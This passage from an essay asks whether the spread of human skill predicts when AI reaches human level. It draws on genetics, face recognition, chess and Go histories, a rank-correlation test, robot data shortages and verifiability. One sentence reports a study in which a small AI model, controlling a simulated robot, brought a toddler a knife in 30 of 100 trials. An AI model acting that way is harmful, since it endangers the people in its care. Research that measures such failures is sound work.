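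A second skill might depend on only 500 genes, with the loss of a point reducing the number of offspring by just 0.1 percent. One percent of gene copies are then faulty, so the average person again carries 10 faulty copies, and the SD is again about 3. The two skills have the same spread, although selection on the first is ten times as strong. In this model, the variance is proportional to the number of genes divided by the strength of selection, so we can't infer the strength of selection from the spread without knowing the number of genes.

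In 2007 the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller used mutation-selection balance to explain how people could still differ in intelligence despite selection. They proposed that so many genes affect the brain that harmful mutations would keep appearing as fast as selection removed them. In a 2007 reply to critics, they called their account "an initial working model". If it is right, the large differences in skill between mathematicians are not evidence that evolution did little to optimize reasoning.

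Later findings are mixed. *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (Penke and Jokela, 2015) concluded that mutations clearly affect very low intelligence, but that differences in the normal range seem surprisingly robust against them. The paper suggested that evolution may have buffered intelligence against mutations (canalization). This would let selection make people alike even while mutations accumulate, which must be possible for the heuristic to work.

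*Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (Hill, Arslan and colleagues, 2018) found more support for the original account. The study included about 20,000 people in Scotland, many of them related, to capture genetic variants that standard DNA tests of unrelated people miss. Common variants explained about 23 percent of the differences in intelligence, and the variants that relatives share explained another 31 percent. Mutation-selection balance predicts a large contribution from rare variants, because selection stops harmful ones from becoming common. However, the 31 percent also includes larger changes in DNA structure, so it doesn't measure the effect of rare mutations alone.

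*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) notes that losing a working copy of a gene lowers reasoning scores more if the gene has been under stronger selection. But it cites an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of the genome explain only 1 percent of the differences among adults. If rare variants matter as much as Hill and colleagues suggest, most of these variants' effect must come from the rest of the genome.

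Even clear evidence of selection against these variants would not show that people had more children because they reasoned better. Hill and colleagues point out that variants associated with higher intelligence also tend to be associated with better health, so selection may act on them because of health. The spread of intelligence is compatible with both Erdil's account and Penke's, so it can't be used to choose between them.

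### Schooling, practice and culture

How much people differ in skill also depends on how they live. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna argue that no trait has a single heritability. In their skin cancer example, genes for skin colour make a large difference to the risk where the sun is strong and nobody has sunscreen. If everyone starts using sunscreen, the genes matter less and heritability should fall. Tanning salons should raise it again by making the difference between pale and dark skin matter more. To their knowledge, nobody has tested these predictions.

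Schooling can move heritability and spread in opposite directions. Suppose genes contribute 40 to the variance in reading scores and unequal schooling contributes 60. Heritability is then 40 percent and the SD is 10. If universal schooling cuts the schooling variance to 10, heritability rises to 80 percent and the SD falls to about 7. A forecaster using the heuristic would now judge reading to be more optimized by evolution than they had before, even though no genes had changed.

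Culture can also widen an inherited gap. Because quick learners tend to practise more, a small difference in learning speed among children can become a large difference in skill by adulthood. This may be one reason the heritability of cognitive ability rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.6 in adulthood in the twin studies that Malawsky and colleagues cite.

Feedback of this kind may help to explain why individual talents are so uneven. Someone can learn mathematics and music easily but never learn to draw, while an equally intelligent friend has the opposite talents. Genes alone seem unlikely to produce such specific differences, because a mutation that affects a type of nerve cell or a large region of the brain should change many skills at once. Programming is also only a few generations old, so evolution has had no time to produce a separate talent for it. Any inherited gift for programming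 must come from older abilities, perhaps including patience, that interest and practice then turn into a narrow skill. Differences in skill among programmers therefore partly reflect differences in these older abilities.

### Face recognition

Our ancestors lived in social groups long before they were human, and confusing a friend with an enemy could be dangerous. Almost everyone also practises recognizing faces every day. If the heuristic's evolutionary reasoning is right, people should differ very little in how well they do it.

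People differ greatly in how well they recognize faces. Their accuracy at matching an unfamiliar face to a line-up of ten ranges from 50 to 96 percent, according to *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*. Super-recognizers succeed at very hard tests, while people with developmental prosopagnosia, or face-blindness, have severe trouble with faces despite having no brain damage. *UNSW Face Test* reports that these differences are stable when people are retested, so luck cannot explain them.

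The reported percentages of people who are super-recognizers or face-blind do not show how widely face recognition skill varies. *UNSW Face Test* puts super-recognizers at 2 to 3 percent of people, and *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* cites reports that about 2 percent are face-blind. Researchers often define such groups as people who score at least two standard deviations from the average. About 2.3 percent of people fall that far out at each end of any normal distribution, however wide it is. *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* notes that the 2 percent figure may be a product of the statistical method.

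Unequal practice does not seem to be the main cause either. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* (Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine, 2014) reviews twin research in which face recognition scores correlated 0.70 between identical twins and 0.29 between non-identical twins, who share about half as much of their varying DNA. If growing up in the same home mattered much, the correlation for non-identical twins would be closer to that for identical twins. *Solving the Border Control Problem* cites another twin study that attributed 61 percent of the differences to genes.

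A general burden of harmful mutations is also an unlikely explanation. Mutations that damage the brain as a whole should lower both face recognition and intelligence, but Yovel and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.01 between the two. Mutations in genes that matter mainly for faces could still be responsible.

A defender of the heuristic could reply that these tests measure the wrong skill. For most of human history, people mainly needed to recognize others they already knew, but the tests use photographs of strangers. Yovel and colleagues describe a study that offers some support for this distinction. People who were good at matching strangers' faces were not especially good at matching familiar ones, but they were good at matching familiar faces shown upside down, as if they were treating the photographs of strangers as patterns.

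This reply works only in part, because the older skill varies too, at least at the lower end. Yovel and colleagues add that memory for strangers' faces correlates with memory for famous faces, and that most face-blind people have trouble with both. *Familial Transmission of Developmental Prosopagnosia* describes a family in which 7 of 13 relatives struggled to recognize people they knew personally.

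The lower end of a skill range may have little to do with the gap between the best and the median. *Individuals who are 'super recognisers' show superior performance on independent measures* finds little evidence that face-blindness and super-recognition are two ends of one range, though researchers often describe them that way. Face-blindness could come from a "broken part" of the kind Barnett describes, while super-recognizers could have some other advantage.

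Differences at the upper end may plausibly exist because the benefits of recognizing faces level off. Someone who lives among 150 people gains a lot from being able to tell them apart, but very little from being able to pick a stranger out of a crowd of thousands. Selection could have brought almost everyone up to the useful level without acting on differences above it. This is a conjecture, because nobody has measured how face recognition affected the number of children people had. It would explain why nearly everyone recognizes their own family but people differ so much on tests with strangers.

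Some evidence of specialization does not depend on the spread in skill. Brain scans show three areas that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, and people become much worse at recognizing faces when they are upside down. Together with the near-zero correlation between face recognition and intelligence, this suggests that the brain processes faces differently from other objects. It is weaker evidence that this specialization evolved, because people who learn to read also develop a brain area that responds to written words, and writing is far too recent for that area to have evolved for reading.

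### When spread is evidence

A small spread is good evidence of selection if the task leaves room for people to do better and they differ little relative to the average, even if they grew up with different schooling and ways of life. The evidence is stronger for a skill that depends on many genes, because mutation would make people differ widely if nothing limited the differences. It is also stronger if rare mutations can ruin the skill, since that proves genes can affect it. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* describes this pattern in physical traits such as height, where selection for middle values keeps variants with large effects rare.

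Walking is a good candidate. Healthy adults everywhere do it about equally well, it needs muscles, nerves and balance to work together, and single mutations can cause diseases that leave people unable to walk.

A large spread is much weaker evidence that evolution neglected a skill. Apart from the explanations suggested by face recognition and intelligence, selection may have been strong for most of the skill's history and weakened recently. Today's spread mainly reflects recent selection and mutation, whereas the quality of the brain's algorithm reflects everything since the ability first appeared. For example, if selection on vision weakened once people lived in villages, eyesight could become more variable while the visual system remained extremely well designed.

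This imbalance matters because the heuristic's predictions that AI will master a skill early all depend on the weaker inference, that a large spread in human skill implies a poor algorithm. A forecaster needs some other reason to think that evolution neglected the skill. One such reason for advanced mathematics is its recent origin. It is harder to find a reason for persuasion, which may have been under selection for as long as people have been able to talk.

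## Comparing skill differences with the dates AI reached human level

The spread heuristic could work as a rule of thumb even if its evolutionary explanation is wrong, as long as AI mastered the skills that vary widely among people first. Checking this requires a date of mastery for each skill, which depends on which people AI has to beat, what help each side gets, and whether they are compared on an exam or on a job.

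### Choosing a date

The date AI reached human level in chess varies by almost fifty years, depending on the level of player used for comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 Elo points, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. A program from 1957 probably played at about 800. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match win doesn't prove the machine is the stronger player, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902. The top of the human range also changes, because the best players now learn from chess programs.

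The median person is an odd threshold for most games, since the median adult doesn't play them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, giving both the same instructions and tools. By that standard, AI probably passed the median at chess about as soon as it could play a full game. The heuristic instead requires a comparison with ordinary people who have practised as long as the best, and AI developers have little reason to recruit such a group. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for the top of the range because the uncertainty around a sample's best score is hard to estimate.

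Records of AI progress often skip the middle of the human range. Poker programs played almost only professionals and other programs, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, so there is little evidence of when they passed an average player. Newer benchmarks can't show when AI passed a level it had already reached before they existed. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in late 2023. The best model already scored 39 percent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Highly educated people from other fields scored 22 percent on one part of the test, so AI had probably passed them before the test existed.

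Whether AI or humans score higher can also depend on the test conditions. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. In a study of medical diagnosis, an AI system solved 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. But the physicians were generalists who could not search the internet or consult colleagues, as doctors normally would.

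AI tends to reach human level on exams before it does on job tasks. In GDPval, an OpenAI test, professionals compared work products from 44 occupations without knowing who had made them. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks, around the time that models were outscoring experts on exam questions. Claims that AI does such work a hundred times faster and more cheaply leave out the time people spend writing the brief and checking the result.

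The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and AI on one scale to avoid choosing a threshold for each test. It started from a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's capability, and added groups of people as if they were AI systems. On technical and scientific tests, AI passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025. In a straight-line projection made when GPT-5 was the strongest model in the data, AI passes the top human performers in October 2027.

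The scale failed when the Lab included common-sense tests, because average people then ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the model rated as very difficult because AI had done poorly on them, while the experts had mostly taken science exams. A single date for "human level" therefore hides the differences between skills that the heuristic is supposed to predict.

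*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's difficulty by the share of the world's people who could do it. In the simplest version, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from existing test results. Such a scale could give comparable dates for when AI reached human level in different skills. But it can't measure how widely a skill varies because, like a ranking, it records how many people reach each level, not how far the best are above the median.

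### How a wide spread delays the last step

Suppose AI passes the median person in year m and then improves by g units a year, and the best person is d units above the median. Then:

year AI passes the best person = m + d/g

According to the heuristic, AI reaches the median person's level earlier at skills where the gap between the median and the best person is wider. But at a given rate of improvement, AI also takes longer to cross a wider gap. For example, suppose AI improves by 2 points a year at two hypothetical skills. At the first, the best person is 40 points above the median, and AI passes the median in 2000. At the second, the gap is 10 points, and AI passes the median in 2010. AI then passes the best person in 2020 at the first skill and in 2015 at the second. The heuristic correctly predicts which skill AI reaches the median in first, but not which skill it reaches the best person's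 level in first.

More generally, if each extra point of spread makes m b years earlier, the prediction for the best person reverses whenever 1/g is larger than b. It reverses in the example because 1/g is half a year and b is a third of a year. The choice of threshold therefore matters more when progress is slow.

Chess programs improved slowly, from a rating of 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. At a steady pace, they would have passed the average player in about 1973 and taken another 32 years to gain the 1,382 points needed to reach Carlsen's rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses yearly ratings that begin with a small chess computer at 1631 in 1984 and pass the best humans by 2005. If the best human rating was Kasparov's 2851, programs gained 58 points a year over that period, and at that rate the same 1,382 points would take about 24 years.

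Go programs needed more than 30 years to cross the human range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that they played better than beginners by 1987 and better than any human by 2017. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Five months later, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new version would beat him in more than half.

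AlphaGo's improvement also shows that g is not constant. Winning 89 percent of games corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. At their average pace, chess programs took more than eight years to gain that many points, although Elo points in different games are not strictly comparable.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the view that AI will cross the human range almost instantly because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are nearly identical. She argues that the less intelligent brains may be damaged copies of the same design, like Barnett's broken machines. Repairing a damaged copy is much easier than inventing the design, which is what AI developers have to do. The histories of chess and Go support her argument.

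AI improved much faster at image classification. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that software took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has recently tended to go from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. If that pace continues, choosing the median or the best human as the benchmark will change the predicted date much less than it did in chess.

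### Picking tasks that fit

Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox may not be a real pattern. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that AI researchers pay attention only to tasks that interest them. They pay little attention to tasks that both people and computers can do, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright an image is. They also spend little time on tasks that neither can do, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and these seem to prove the paradox.

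To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 400 tasks whose difficulty for people is unrelated to their difficulty for AI. Suppose also that researchers discuss 90 percent of the tasks that are hard for only people or only AI, and 10 percent of the rest.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 tasks, 10 discussed | 100 tasks, 90 discussed |
| Hard for people | 100 tasks, 90 discussed | 100 tasks, 10 discussed |

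The two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated across all 400 tasks, but among the 200 that researchers discuss, their correlation is (10 × 10 − 90 × 90) / (100 × 100), or −0.8. The choice of which tasks to discuss is therefore enough to produce a strong version of Moravec's paradox.

Memory can have the same effect. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces makes a better story than one that adds 2 and 3, so it is easier to remember.

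Within a single field, tasks that are hard for people often seem to be hard for AI too. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people and AI tend to fail on the same items once researchers measure difficulty well. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI applications for businesses, found a correlation of about 0.81 between human and AI scores across tasks. However, the human participants could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that built the applications on the AI side, so the model's strengths and weaknesses could explain some of the correlation. Erdil also rejects the idea that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. He thinks they would be correlated if natural selection had not improved some human abilities far more than others.

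Narayanan's objection is weaker against the spread heuristic than against the popular paradox, because a task can be hard without having a wide spread. For example, predicting stock prices is hard, but once luck is removed, few people are much better at it than others, so the heuristic gives no reason to expect early success from AI. Tic-tac-toe fits the heuristic less well. Nearly all adults play it equally well, so AI should have learned it late, but it was one of the easiest skills for AI. A defender can reply that the game leaves no room to excel, but that doesn't apply to judging brightness. A cheap light meter does this better than any person, even though it is part of vision, one of the oldest abilities.

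He is also right that no one has properly tested the idea. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses variation in performance to help estimate which US jobs AI will affect, but it applies the idea without testing it.

His claims about reasoning have held up less well. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested whether AI could choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It set eight problems in AI research and allowed up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. The model under test and 24 human experts designed experiments, and the same separate AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments for all of them, so differences in coding ability could not affect the comparison.

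Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, did better than the best expert attempts. They needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach a given score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems, but even its lower end is above 1, which would mean equal performance. AI had therefore surpassed experts at a substantial part of research, though the test did not measure the ability to choose which problems were worth solving.

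Narayanan's explanation holds up better than his conclusion. He suggested that AI struggles with legal reasoning because it can't get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of arguments. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer could score quickly, so their result doesn't show how well AI reasons when nobody can check the answer for months.

### A rough test on ten tasks

The table below compares ten tasks to illustrate how such a test works. It is not evidence for or against the heuristic, because the spreads are in different units and some entries are guesses.

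| Task | Best or expert performer against an ordinary one | AI passes ordinary people | AI passes experts or the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2,900 times the odds of winning | 1973 | 2006 |
| Go | second, by judgment | 2002 | 2017 |
| Limit poker | third, by judgment | 1997 | January 2015 |
| Competition mathematics | 14 times the odds of a right answer | 2022 | mid-2025 |
| Graduate science questions | 8 times the odds of a right answer | 2023 | late 2024 |
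| Matching faces | 5 times the odds of a right answer | 2014 | 2018 |
| Programming | 2.1 times the output | early 2024 | early 2025 |
| Labelling photographs | half the errors | 2013 | February 2015 |
| Driving | 1.7 times the output | late 2024 | 2026 |
| Household chores | 1.4 times the output | not by late 2026 | not by late 2026 |

The chess figure comes from the 1,382-point Elo gap. The mathematics and science figures use scores that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected. The mathematics scores come from just two people, a computer science PhD student who got 40 percent and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist who got 90 percent. In science, the outsiders scored 22 percent, which is no better than guessing among four options, so the test was too hard to measure how far below the experts they were.

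The figure for faces assumes that the median person is halfway, in odds, between the two ends of the human range, which are accuracies of 50 and 96 percent. The last three figures for output use Hunter and colleagues' results for jobs of high, medium and low complexity. These figures compare the 99th percentile with the average and assume a normal distribution, although Hunter and colleagues did not find one in complex jobs. They also did not measure programmers, drivers or people doing housework separately.

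Most of the dates come from the histories and comparisons above. The date for ordinary Go players is the midpoint between 1987 and 2017. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates better-than-average poker to a program called Loki in 1997, and unbeatable limit poker, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, to Cepheus in 2015. It also gives February 2015 as the date software first beat a person at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. The face recognition dates are the usual ones for when software matched ordinary people, and later trained examiners, on photographs. Programming covers tasks of about two hours, and the mathematics date marks a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which several contestants reach every year.

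Driving has unusually good evidence from real work. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024. The taxis had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, although their rate was higher in Austin. By March 2026 they had driven more than 220 million miles with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to Quartz (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues also compared Waymo with human drivers, matching vehicle types, road types and locations. But all the comparisons are with average drivers, and the taxis use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The 2026 date for passing the best drivers is therefore a guess based on the size of the difference.

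To calculate a rank correlation, rank the tasks from widest to narrowest spread and from earliest to latest date. Then square the difference between each task's two ranks and add up the squares:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With the dates for ordinary people, the sum is 28 and n is 10, so the correlation is 1 − 168/990, or 0.83. Tasks with wider spreads came much earlier. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.96, but they are not, and modest changes have a large effect:

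- Using the dates for experts or the best people lowers the correlation to 0.71. AI probably passed ordinary Go players about a decade before it could label photographs as well as a beginner, but it passed the trained photo labeller two years before it passed the best Go player.
- Poker is third because a strong player will almost certainly win over thousands of hands. In a single hand, luck matters far more than skill. If poker moves to last place for that reason, the correlation with the ordinary-person dates falls from 0.83 to 0.41.
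- Replacing driving and household chores with Narayanan's two easy tasks, tic-tac-toe and judging brightness, changes the correlation from 0.83 to −0.15. Both new tasks have tiny spreads and very early dates.

The last change matters most because anyone can get a strong correlation or none just by choosing which tasks to include, without measuring anything new or disputing any dates. A convincing test would need to draw its tasks at random from a list made for another purpose, such as a government catalogue of job activities, and finalize the ranking of tasks by skill spread before looking up any dates.

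Labelling photographs also fits badly in the original ten, ranking eighth for spread but fourth for date. Narayanan notes that people used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind that breakthrough in the 1980s, but it also needed graphics chips, which the field had only recently begun to use.

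### Erdil's forecasts two years later

Erdil published his four forecasts on 27 December 2024, so they can be checked against almost two years of later evidence.

He was right about research reasoning. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored well enough for a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems. A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified gold-medal score, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. TasteVal then showed AI surpassing experts at designing experiments. Since December 2025, the computing advantage of the leading models on that test has doubled about every three months, although their final scores have improved no faster than before.

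Erdil's prediction of partial or full automation was also correct for software, where partial automation has clearly happened. In TasteVal, an AI system wrote the code for every experiment, including those that human experts designed. The results for larger projects are less one-sided. On most tasks in *AppSci-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than the better of two people who had up to about four hours and an AI assistant. Their assistant used the same model, which shows how far automation had gone by late 2026.

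The evidence for art is thinner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates AI as superhuman at still images but adds that it needs human input. This is one author's judgment, and it doesn't cover novels or music. Burnell and colleagues warn that the quality of creative work is highly subjective, which makes it hard to say when AI has passed the median artist, let alone the best one. The forecast looks at least partly right for images and is hard to score for other kinds of art.

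The management forecast is even harder to judge. Erdil expected AI to make senior managers much more productive while people kept the jobs, so it isn't evidence against his forecast that people still run companies. The closest tests are two simulations described by Margondai and colleagues. In one, the best agents completed about 30 percent of tasks at an imaginary software company. In the other, every model running a simple vending business sometimes failed and never recovered. Neither test measured whether AI helps a human executive, and the results, from 2024 and 2025, are weak evidence about current models.

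The two clear successes are weaker evidence for the heuristic than they seem. By the time Erdil published, AI had already won its Olympiad silver, and that same month OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7 percent on GPQA, well above the experts' score. Someone who knew nothing about differences in human skill could have extended those trends and predicted rapid progress in mathematics, science and software. A correct forecast about a skill at which AI was still failing would have been stronger evidence, and management was the closest of the four to such a skill.

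His forecast that manual work would resist automation has mostly held so far. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of real household tasks. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, concluded that robots were closer to practical use for folding laundry and tidying than for other chores, and that robots typically worked 3 to 10 times more slowly than people. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a better result from the robot maker Figure AI, whose robots completed 56 percent of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. But it also cites an assessment that a humanoid on sale to consumers still needed a remote human operator for most tasks.

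Even in simulation, AI still does some household chores much better than others. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) fully completed 41.4 percent of its attempts at 50 simulated chores. It picked up trash in all ten attempts but cooked bacon properly in only two.

Skill at language and reasoning only partly carries over to controlling robots. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on about 1,950 hours of human demonstrations. They then let OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 tasks. It met 64 percent of the goals on average, compared with 11 percent for the specialized model. They chose those tasks because GPT-6 Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison exaggerates its general advantage, but the result is still surprising for a model not built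 to control robots.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models that nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In one scenario designed to bring out failures, the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

Driving is the main exception to Erdil's prediction that jobs that rely heavily on perception and movement would be difficult to automate. Rivière and Denain find the same division across robotics. Companies already sell robots that navigate, but robots that handle objects are mostly still limited to simple, controlled settings. Animals have navigated for hundreds of millions of years, and nearly everyone can do it, so neither the age of the skill nor how common it is explains why machines could drive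 through a city before they could clear a table.

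## Separating skill differences from data, feedback and computing power

A car can record what its cameras see and how the driver uses the wheel and pedals, so ordinary driving can produce training data. Clearing a table by hand leaves no similar record. That difference alone could explain why machines learned to drive first, however much people's skill varies at either task. A fair test of the spread heuristic therefore has to compare it with explanations based on data abundance, verifiability, computing power and research effort.

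### The shortage of robot data

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) puts the training data of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and cites an estimate that 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

Robots have no such stock to learn from, because each training example must pair camera images with the robot's own movements. These examples usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while the system records images and joint positions. This occupies both a robot and a person, and operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. Lambert (2023) likewise wrote in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*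 that robotics datasets have to be built, not scraped from the web. He thought that enough data might eventually overcome Moravec's paradox.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, collecting as much robot data would take 100,000 years.

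The 100,000-year figure describes the size of the data gap better than the time needed to close it. If the stock of robot data doubled every year, it would grow from one year to 100,000 in about 17 years. Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) reports that China's supply of robot data is growing rapidly, although robot makers find the quality inconsistent and say that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories. Robots may also need less than 100,000 years of data, since a person who is awake for 16 hours a day has only about 12 years of waking experience by age 18.

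That comparison exposes a weakness in Erdil's argument, which relies on AI having at least as much data as a person. Robots with one year of recordings had less experience of handling objects than a three-year-old. Their clumsiness could come from a lack of data, which makes it poor evidence that evolution gave people an excellent algorithm for using their hands. Even for vision, AI's advantage in data is in dispute. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models.

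Parcel sorting is a better test for an algorithmic gap. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose sorting machines collected 22 years of data in four years. A person sorting parcels for 2,000 hours a year would need about 96 years to get that much practice, yet the machines still drop a package a few times an hour. If human sorters drop far fewer, that gives Erdil's account some support, but Goldberg gives no figure for people.

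According to Goldberg, simulated practice can replace recordings when robots learn to fly, walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for learning to handle objects. The outcome of a grasp depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of whatever the robot touches, and an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but this doesn't solve the problem because nobody can reliably recover exact finger movements from flat images.

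Walking and handling objects are both ancient skills that nearly everyone has, so the heuristic gives no reason to expect robots to learn one long before the other, but the quality of the simulations used to train them does.

Data from one task can also improve performance at another. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this in an economy where work produces data as a by-product. Goldberg describes the same process at Waymo, where robot taxis collect data that helps them learn adjacent skills such as merging on highways. If AI masters one task because it has just mastered a similar one, comparisons across tasks can't treat the two dates as independent evidence.

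### Tasks that a computer can score

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks the best predictor of whether a task will be automated is whether AI can practise it. He says this requires being able to restart the task, attempt it many times, and reward each attempt automatically. In the 1980s, he says, the best predictor would have been whether a programmer could write out the rules.

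Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, made a similar argument in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
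- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Sudoku has most of these properties, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A new diet has few of them, since anyone can invent one in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Fast scoring allows more attempts, which Wei thinks is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

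His evidence is weaker than his mechanism. He points out that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to score. But he also says that a hard-to-score benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few such tasks for comparison. His law is also difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". For example, anyone with a computer can check the factors of a 2,000-digit number by multiplying them, but if AI never learned to find such factors, a defender of the law could say that the task was impossible.

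Verifiability also depends on data. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained models to write programs with proofs that a computer can check, a task with clear scores but few examples to learn from. In the training method it used, a problem is useful only if some of the model's attempts succeed and others fail. If the model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, then:

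chance of a useful problem = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

When a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, 99 percent of problems are useful for training. At a success rate of 10 percent, 57 percent are useful, and at one in a thousand, fewer than 1 percent are. A perfect scoring system therefore helps little until the model sometimes succeeds, which it usually learns to do from existing examples. Adding separate scores for data and verifiability would miss this interaction.

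In other cases, scoring can replace human examples. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned without records of human play. In robotics, *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that training a robot on its own successful attempts at four tasks, picked out by an automatic checker, worked about as well as training it on the same number of human demonstrations. If checkers like this work for more tasks, the shortage of human recordings will matter less.

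When an AI model checks the answers, how verifiable a task is depends on the model as well as the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models are generally better at checking answers on tasks they are better at solving. Checking was more useful for mathematics and Sudoku than for recalling facts, where recognizing the right answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Computing power and effort

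If Moravec was right to blame slow hardware, AI should master tasks in order of how much computing they need. This is hard to tell apart from the evolutionary explanation, because an ability that evolution has worked on for a long time may also use a large part of the brain. If computing power was the obstacle, known methods should start to work once the hardware is fast enough, as they did for labelling photographs in 2012. But if the brain has a better algorithm, researchers will still have to find one after the hardware catches up.

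Better algorithms may also come from more computing. In his 2025 essay, Erdil estimates how much computing AI developers would need to find algorithms that match the brain's. He puts the total used so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 operations and the upper limit of what they could need at 10^45. He treats each power of ten in between as equally likely to be enough. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 or more powers of ten, which gives a chance of about 20 percent. He halves this to about 10 percent because the model may be wrong. The estimate doesn't rank tasks, but it means computing power and algorithms are not fully separate explanations.

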